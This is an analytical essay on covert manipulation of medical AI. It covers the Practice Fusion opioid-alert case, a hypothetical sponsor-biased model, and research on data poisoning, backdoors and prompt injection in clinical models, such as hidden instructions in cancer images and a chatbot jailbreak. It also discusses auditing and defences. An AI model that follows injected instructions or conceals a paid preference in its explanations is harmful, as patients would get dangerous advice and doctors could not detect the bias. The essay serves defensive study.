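| Alert | When it appeared | What it asked the doctor to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pain threshold | Record a pain score from 0 to 10 |
| 2 | Two or more scores of at least 4 within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain | Give the patient a questionnaire, the Brief Pain Inventory |
| 3 | Two scores of at least 4 within four months, or chronic pain and a completed questionnaire | Create a treatment plan |

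For the treatment plan, the doctor chose from an alphabetical menu of ten options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. One option was opioid therapy, with "long-acting/extended release" in brackets, but the menu named no brand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations* states that the companies presented the alerts to doctors as objective medical guidance.

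The alerts ran from 6 July 2016 until spring 2019 and went off about 230 million times. In the first five months, they appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients.

### What the sponsor decided

Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. Their director of electronic marketing, who was not a doctor, asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. He hoped it would prompt them to consider changing the treatment. According to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the marketing team also chose the pain questionnaire, and the director had to approve the alert's logic. In April 2016, a Purdue physician listed concerns about the project, including that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids and that the companies "can't look as if we are directing information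 or therapy".

In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published new guidelines on opioids for chronic pain. Staff at both companies read them but did not build them into the alert:

| CDC guideline | The alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids | Listed opioids on an equal footing with the others |
| Start with immediate-release opioids | Offered extended-release opioids to patients who had never taken an opioid |
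| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them for milder pain and for separate bouts of acute pain |

The companies took most of the menu from a medical journal article that was not meant as a guide to treating chronic pain. They added opioids to the menu and left out the article's advice on screening patients for addiction.

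The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*, objects that the government discounted research the companies had cited. The menu looks fairly innocent on its own, since nine of its ten options were not opioids and a doctor could choose any of them. Without evidence of the companies' motives, the departures from the guidelines might have passed for an honest medical disagreement.

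### Whether the alert changed prescribing

Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. Prosecutors charged that the alerts caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit that charge only if it broke the agreement. The higher rate does not prove that the alerts caused extra prescriptions, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would probably see more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway.

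The companies had early signs that the alert was working. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the worst result of any treatment it compared. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients who were hardest to treat, so the figure doesn't show that the drugs worked badly, but it gave the companies no medical reason to encourage the drugs' use. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the alert, but it ran for more than two years afterwards.

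### How investigators proved the scheme

The contract was misleading about the project's purpose, which was clear from internal messages. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. Notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. Before one pitch, a Practice Fusion employee told colleagues to leave the forecast of Purdue's financial return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

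Investigators could also compare the alert's rules with the guidelines line by line. The alert's criteria and menu showed that the software offered extended-release opioids to patients with moderate pain, so investigators didn't have to infer this from thousands of prescriptions.

The government had difficulty getting the records. Practice Fusion repeatedly told it that the company had found nothing troubling, and prosecutors conducted part of the investigation in secret. Steven Mack, the company's main contact with Purdue, deleted hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop and pleaded guilty in 2021 to attempting to obstruct the investigation. The government still obtained enough evidence to make Practice Fusion put more than 400 documents online, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*.

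Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in January 2020:

| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 |
| Forfeiture of Purdue's payments | $959,700 |
| Civil settlement, federal share | $113,374,952 |
| Civil settlement, states' share | $5,267,048 |

Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme, but the civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had lied to get its software certified. Much of the settlement may have been for this other conduct. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleges that sponsors chose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when they appeared and sometimes wrote the text.

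The alert's simple rules helped investigators but did not protect patients while it was running. Doctors saw the pop-up and the menu but not the contract or the emails. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used the software for five years, told the Los Angeles Times that she learned of the partnership only when the case became public (*In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, 2020). Manipulation can therefore go unnoticed even in an interpretable system if nobody independent examines it.

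### The same preference inside a learned model

Suppose a drug maker pays the developer of an AI system to make the system favour one painkiller. During training, the developer gives the system a small reward for recommending that drug whenever several treatments would be reasonable. The preference ends up spread across billions of numbers inside the system and isn't written down as a rule.

Each recommendation could be defensible. For a patient whose back pain has not responded to two other drugs, the system might recommend the sponsor's drug and cite the pain and the two failures, both of which her doctor would find in the chart. The explanation would leave out the system's preference for the sponsor's drug, much as ChatGPT-5 almost never mentioned the planted hint that had changed its answers to exam questions.

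Investigators could still look for contracts and emails, but a model can also acquire a commercial preference without anyone planning it. For example, a developer might train a model on records from practices that used Practice Fusion's software between 2016 and 2019. If the alert changed what those doctors prescribed, the model could learn the altered prescribing as ordinary medical practice, and investigators would have no incriminating message to find.

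Advertising already pays for some of the AI tools that doctors and patients use. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, is free to verified US users and sells advertising, a business model much like Practice Fusion's. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT and said that they would not influence its answers or appear near health topics. A labelled advertisement beside an answer is different from a secret payment to change the answer. In 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a salesperson by email that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not. But a doctor who uses an opaque system can't check for herself whether its owner keeps advertising and advice separate.

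### How many prescriptions an auditor must compare

An auditor could look for a hidden preference by comparing recommendations from the suspect system with those from a neutral one. If the two systems advise similar groups of patients, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of patients for whom the neutral system recommends the drug, and *p*₂ is the share for whom the skewed system does. The number 7.85 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. In this invented example, the neutral system recommends the drug to 10% of patients:

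| Skewed system recommends it to | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 12% | 3,800 |
| 11% | 14,700 |

Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. A doctor who sees a few dozen such patients a year would never notice a shift of one percentage point, but across a million patients it would mean 10,000 extra recommendations.

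A profitable shift can be even smaller. The 2,777 extra patients in Practice Fusion's forecast were about 0.04% of the 7.5 million whose visits set off the alert in its first five months. If 1% of patients would have received the drug anyway, an auditor would need more than 1.1 million patients in each comparison group to detect an increase of that size. Focusing on patients with chronic pain could reduce that number, but the auditor would first have to guess that the increase was among them.

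The audit is even harder if the auditor doesn't know which drug to look for. An auditor who tested 1,000 drugs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would expect about 50 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would raise the number of patients needed from the 14,700 in the table to about 45,000.

The task is much easier if the auditor can run the same cases through versions of the model from before and after the sponsor's involvement. If the later version switches to the sponsor's drug in 1% of cases and never switches away from it, about 800 cases would usually be enough. Random variation in the model's answers would raise that number. The comparison also requires the developer to have kept the earlier version. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to keep all versions of its code that it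 used in government testing or certification. A similar rule for AI would have to cover the trained model and the data used to develop it.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic also suggests that access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The goal was to exploit flaws in the software that scored the model's answers, not to sell a drug, and the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial medical system would usually have less access and would not know whether there was anything to find.

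### Disclosure and audits as an alternative to explanations

People who value testing above explanation can reply that patients can be protected from bias that a sponsor has paid for, even if a system cannot explain individual recommendations. Companies would have to disclose who funds a tool, and independent auditors would check its outputs.

The Practice Fusion case gives this reply considerable support. Explaining a single alert would have been useless, because the true explanation was that the patient had twice reported a pain score of at least 4. The doctor would have learned much more from a notice that the maker of OxyContin had paid for the alert. Disclosure would also help auditors know which drug to test. Practice Fusion's own analysts saw prescriptions shift within five months, so outsiders with the same data might have seen the shift too.

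But a company that is breaking the law is unlikely to disclose it voluntarily, and audits can measure the wrong thing. According to the criminal charges, the companies presented a research poster on the alert's results, which reported that the share of treatment plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2% but left out what doctors had prescribed. The alert had also greatly increased the number of plans. At those percentages, if a practice went from 1,000 plans to 2,000, the number with opioids would rise from 331 to 404.

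The settlement addressed both weaknesses. For three years, an independent organisation had to approve every sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required it to hire medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor, who would check that each alert was medically appropriate and "commercially neutral". Experts can do much of this for a rule-based alert by reading its criteria, but for an opaque model they would have to rely on large comparisons like those above. Interpretable models therefore have an advantage here, even if explanations of single cases do not. Anyone reading the rules would still need medical knowledge, since none of the alert's rules mentioned Purdue.

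Audits are also better at supporting sanctions than redress. In the example where the sponsor's payment raises recommendations from 10% to 11% of patients, one in 11 patients who are recommended the drug are recommended it because of the payment. A regulator could fine the company on that evidence. But each patient harmed by the drug could show only a 9% chance that she received it because of the payment, far below the 50% that courts generally require.

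## Experiments in tampering with medical AI

Purdue could skew prescribing because the software's owner agreed to help. An outsider has to tamper without the owner's knowledge, and researchers have tested two main ways of doing so. Data poisoning plants false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. Prompt injection hides instructions in something the finished system reads, such as a scan or a doctor's note, so that it follows them instead of doing its task.

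### False medical facts in training text

Developers train large language models on more text than anyone could check, much of it from the open internet. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced only 0.001% of the text in The Pile, a popular training collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to repeat medical errors.

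Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which false text about vaccines made up one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This was about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, an increase that any single user would struggle to notice.

Standard medical tests did not reveal the damage either, since the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. These tests cover so many subjects that a fault in one hardly affects the total. If five of a test's 1,000 questions are about vaccines, a model that normally gets 80% right would lose at most half a percentage point by getting all five wrong, and chance alone can easily move such a score by more than a point. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) adds that neither later adjustments to the model nor letting it look up documents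 solved the problem.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 85.7%, so the positive predictive value was

0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 80%

About one warning in five was therefore a false alarm, and the share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers are rarer there than in the test. A database of facts also can't detect when an answer leaves out a necessary warning. But the check works without an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

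A huge training set may offer less protection against tampering than one would expect. Anthropic found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About the same number was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much training data they had. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to hospitals, using the hypothetical case of an insider who slips 250 altered images into a set of a million.

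Anthropic drew a narrower conclusion. The company had planted a low-stakes behaviour and said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In an interview with Karolinska Institutet (2026), the hospital analysis's claim also sounds more cautious: 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough "in some settings".

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a general model to medicine by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example questions and answers. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on answers about real hospital patients. Some versions learned from sound answers and others from harmful ones. These are the results for GPT-4o:

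| Advice | After clean examples | After poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The effect grew with the share of poisoned examples, and a strong effect required many of them. A developer who read a random sample would therefore have a good chance of noticing the poisoning. They would be much less likely to notice it in a sample of The Pile, where only one token in 100,000 was false.

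Yang and colleagues conclude that poisoning had little or no effect on scores in three medical exams, but their figures are mixed. Scores fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on one exam when vaccine advice was poisoned, and from 67.7% to 61.2% on another when drug advice was poisoned. Both drops are at least three times the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the model that ordered needless scans scored slightly higher than its unpoisoned version on all three exams. A hospital has no unpoisoned version for comparison, so it would not know that a score of 69.9% was a bad sign.

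The team examined the weights (adjustable numbers) of one model, Llama-3.3 70B, and found that fine-tuning on poisoned examples produced larger weights than fine-tuning on clean ones. Shrinking the largest weights cut the attack's success rate for needless X-rays from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on the advice that was easiest to corrupt. The comparison used models trained on 50% or 100% poisoned examples, so a subtler attack might leave no visible trace in the weights.

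An attacker can also edit a finished model. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false biomedical facts while preserving its performance on other tasks. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point out that privacy rules often lead hospitals to run open models on their own computers. Hospitals that download these models need to know who has altered them.

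### Hidden instructions in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models that read both images and text in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see, three for each of six types of image: CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they added instructions meant to make the model overlook the cancer. Some of the instructions were too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

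| Model | Cancers missed without the instructions | Cancers missed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacks required access only to the models' inputs, not to their internal workings. They worked on every type of image, though less often on ultrasound than on CT. Even without tampering, these general-purpose models missed far too many obvious cancers for a hospital to rely on them. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the technology but doesn't measure the risk from any clinical product.

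A radiologist who opened one of these images would still see the tumour. That protection is lost when an attacker changes what the scan visibly shows. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add false lung tumours to CT scans and remove real ones, and the altered scans fooled both radiologists and detection software. A perfect explanation of the software's diagnosis would not have helped, because it would have accurately described the altered scan.

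### Attacks on newer models

The models in the oncology study date from 2024. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with injections and in four of 108 without. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 75 of the 108 conversations with injections.

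The team then used a single scenario to test whether the injection could make three flagship models of the time recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in five of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None recommended it without the injection. Five runs is a small sample, and an attack with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about one time in 20.

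In the main test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed her message before it reached the model. Such code could presumably also change the answer on her screen, even if the model had given good advice. The result is more worrying for systems that read outside documents, because an attacker would only need to get one document into the patient's file.

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) studied software that wrote reports on invented hospital patients using their notes, X-rays and records of similar cases. Kearns attacked an insecure version and then a redesign that split the work between several AI agents, each with access only to the data and tools it needed. The experiments used five small models, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026.

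| Aim of the attack | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Leak data, misuse tools or replace the report | 26 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Change the diagnosis through records of similar cases | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis through the patient's notes | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

Limiting permissions worked well against attacks that needed forbidden data or tools. In six trials, the model still tried to use a forbidden tool, and the software blocked it. But changing a diagnosis requires no special permission, since writing the diagnosis is the agent's job. Such an attack is also the hardest to notice because the report looks normal. Kearns alone built the defences, ran the attacks and scored them, and grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results, so the table is better evidence of the pattern than of exact rates.

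Success rates vary widely with how researchers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public, non-medical contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contest counted every failed attempt and required successful attacks to go unnoticed, whereas Lee's team used attacks it had already refined. Attackers can also keep trying. At a 0.5% success rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

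A model may follow an injected instruction without endangering anyone, for example by changing only the format of its answer. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases, therefore measures how often an attack leads to serious clinical harm.

### The attack on Doctronic's public chatbot

In January 2026, soon after Utah's prescription pilot began, the security firm Mindgard attacked a public Doctronic chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the testers got it to triple a dose of OxyContin, spread false claims about vaccines and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. One tester called the chatbot among the easiest targets of his career. Mindgard twice reported the flaws to Doctronic, whose support system closed the request both times.

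Doctronic replied that the Utah system works differently. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the company says the system checks doses against outside databases and that no conversation can override the pilot's limits, which rule out controlled drugs such as OxyContin. Mindgard had altered the chatbot's answers only in its own sessions.

This is a good reply to the most alarming result, because separate software can refuse to send a prescription whatever dose the chatbot names. The reply is weaker for renewals that the rules allow. A patient could still get a blood thinner by concealing her bleeding, which takes no technical skill. Mindgard said it could neither prove nor disprove that a separate Utah version existed, so the public has to rely on what Doctronic and the state say about how well that version resists attack.

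### Whether tampering has harmed a patient

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider injuring a patient by tampering with a clinical AI system in use. Mindgard attacked a chatbot in public use, but only in Mindgard's own sessions. Most of the other experiments used simulations, old records or test versions. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attacks on hospitals, including one on the allocation of transplant organs, but label them projections, "not documented incidents".

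One reason may be a lack of motive. Criminals can already make money by locking a hospital's records and demanding a ransom, and profiting from a stranger's wrong diagnosis is harder. The motive is stronger for people who gain from a particular recommendation, such as a company that sells a drug or a patient who wants that drug.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a planted error can look like an ordinary one. A system that misses 5% of cancers will miss about 100 in 2,000, and chance will often move that number by ten, so ten extra misses caused by tampering would not stand out. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. This is an informed guess, because there are no real cases to measure. They add that privacy laws can slow detection by restricting comparisons between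 patients and hospitals.

### Does opacity create the weakness?

Third, the critics claim that opacity makes manipulation hard to notice. The experiments give little support to the stronger claim that opacity is the reason these systems are easy to manipulate.

*When your AI reads the ransom note*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on a radiology congress, explains that prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data in the same form. Even if engineers could trace every step from a hidden instruction to a false diagnosis, they would still have to change the system to stop the model from following the instruction.

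Data poisoning works on readable models too. In an invented hospital, 200 of 1,000 pneumonia patients with liver disease die, compared with 10% of the others. A logistic regression trained on the true records adds 0.81 points to the log odds of death for liver disease. If someone changes some of the recorded deaths to survivals, the model learns a different number:

| Deaths falsely recorded as survivals | Predicted risk with liver disease | Points for liver disease |
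|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +0.81 |
| 60 | 14% | +0.38 |
| 110 | 9% | −0.12 |

With 110 false records, the model shows liver disease as protecting patients, and a doctor reading it would object, as she would to the asthma rule. With 60, liver disease still raises the predicted risk, so she would probably find nothing wrong. But a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 15% would now send these patients with liver disease home.

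Reading an interpretable model therefore exposes crude poisoning but can miss a moderate shift. If the model were opaque, she couldn't see even crude poisoning by reading the weights, but she could find it by adding liver disease to test records and watching the predicted risk. A backdoor is harder to find that way because she would have to guess the trigger. Reading a small formula would show that it has no place for a trigger, which is the best security argument for interpretable models. Abtahi and colleagues also favour interpretable models, but they did not test whether these resist poisoning better than opaque ones.

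Explanations added to an opaque model are less dependable. Kearns warns that a model asked how it reached an answer may invent the explanation, and a hidden instruction could go unmentioned, just as the hints planted in exam questions did. Someone who controls a model can also build it so that the explanation method gives misleading results. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues made openly biased models appear harmless when explained with a common method of estimating Shapley values.

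Even without an attacker, a model's description of a scan may depend little on the scan. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that models kept giving the same answers after researchers removed the lesions. A doctor who read only the answer would think it was based on something in the scan.

Goh and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a poisoned model may pass an exam, but its faulty logic is far more likely to show when it has to work through a complex case. The experiments on written reasoning give some reason to doubt this.

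A model's reasons do help when a doctor can check them against outside sources. Some of the injections in Lee's study gave the model invented research or guidelines. If the model cited an invented guideline, a doctor who looked it up would find that it didn't exist. But she would need time to look, and a patient using a chatbot alone might not know where to start.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

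Published details can help attackers. Mindgard's testers got Doctronic's chatbot to reveal parts of its hidden instructions, and what they learned about its safeguards helped them mislead it. A list of training sources helps a hospital judge a model, but an attacker can also use it to choose which websites to target. If an insurer published the exact formula for approving treatment, a dishonest clinic could see which entry to falsify.

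Secrecy is poor protection, though, because hidden instructions leak. Goh and colleagues cite a study in which an attack over several turns raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%, and almost fully exposed the instructions of some. The oncology attacks needed no secret information. Security engineers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they try to design it so that this knowledge isn't enough to break it.

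Defenders often need access to a model's internals. The trace of poisoning in Llama was visible only because its weights are public. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, the teams that succeeded had access that the team that failed did not. But public weights also let attackers alter a model or practise on it in private.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by giving independent auditors full access under a duty of confidentiality, and by publishing test results and the general origin of its data. That would not satisfy a patient who wants to know the rules herself. Openness also does not guarantee interpretability, since a model that anyone can download, such as Llama, may still be opaque.

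### Comparing the defences

Most of the defences that researchers have proposed require no explanation of any output:

| Defence | Needs an explanation | Evidence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data sources | no | No measured effect in these studies | False records from a trusted insider |
| Digital fingerprints of files | no | Common practice for ordinary software | Faults that were there before the fingerprint |
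| Limited permissions | no | Attacks outside the task fell from 21.7% to 2.5% | False diagnoses |
| Database of medical facts | no | Caught 91.9% of harmful content | Omissions and facts it lacks |
| Second copy of the same model | no | Did not help three of four models | Whatever fools the first copy |
| Reading an interpretable model | yes | Exposed an accidental error about asthma | Plausible shifts |
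| Reading a model's stated reasons | yes | Reasons often left out a planted hint | Errors with believable reasons |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel of an image or one weight of a model. If a scanner fingerprints and signs each image, software can detect tampering on the way to the radiologist. A model's fingerprint can confirm that the hospital runs the version the developer released, but not that this version was free of tampering. Goh and colleagues therefore want developers to document where training data came from and how they filtered it.

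A second system helps only if the attack doesn't fool it as well. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. This did not work for Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core, perhaps because the second copy was vulnerable to the same hidden text. A written reminder to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three models.

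Different systems should do better, but how a developer connects them matters. Kearns's software included a separate image classifier for Covid-19, which did not read text and so could not follow an injected instruction. However, the classifier's result passed through the language model that wrote the report, which could change it. Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy the result straight into the report and flag any disagreement. This seems a promising way to protect the diagnosis, though Kearns has not tested it.

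Abtahi and colleagues propose running several varied models and investigating cases where they disagree. Their proposal is also untested, and few disagreements would come from tampering. If someone tampered with ten of 100,000 cases, a second model might disagree in nine of them. If it also disagreed in 10% of the other cases for innocent reasons, only about one disagreement in 1,100 would involve a tampered case. Staff could still use the disagreements to catch ordinary errors, but to detect an attack they would have to look for patterns, such as clusters of disagreements around one drug, supplier or patient group.

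Goh and colleagues make human approval the last safeguard for important actions, such as changing a patient's record. Approval works only if the person looks at evidence the attacker hasn't touched. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer can catch a hidden instruction, but one who reads only the finished report has no better chance of spotting the problem than the doctors who followed planted errors from ChatGPT. The third phase of Utah's pilot would remove human approval for most renewals.

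Lee and colleagues want regulators to make developers attack their own systems before release, and complain that neither American nor European rules require this. The EU's AI Act comes closer than they acknowledge, because it requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But these duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.
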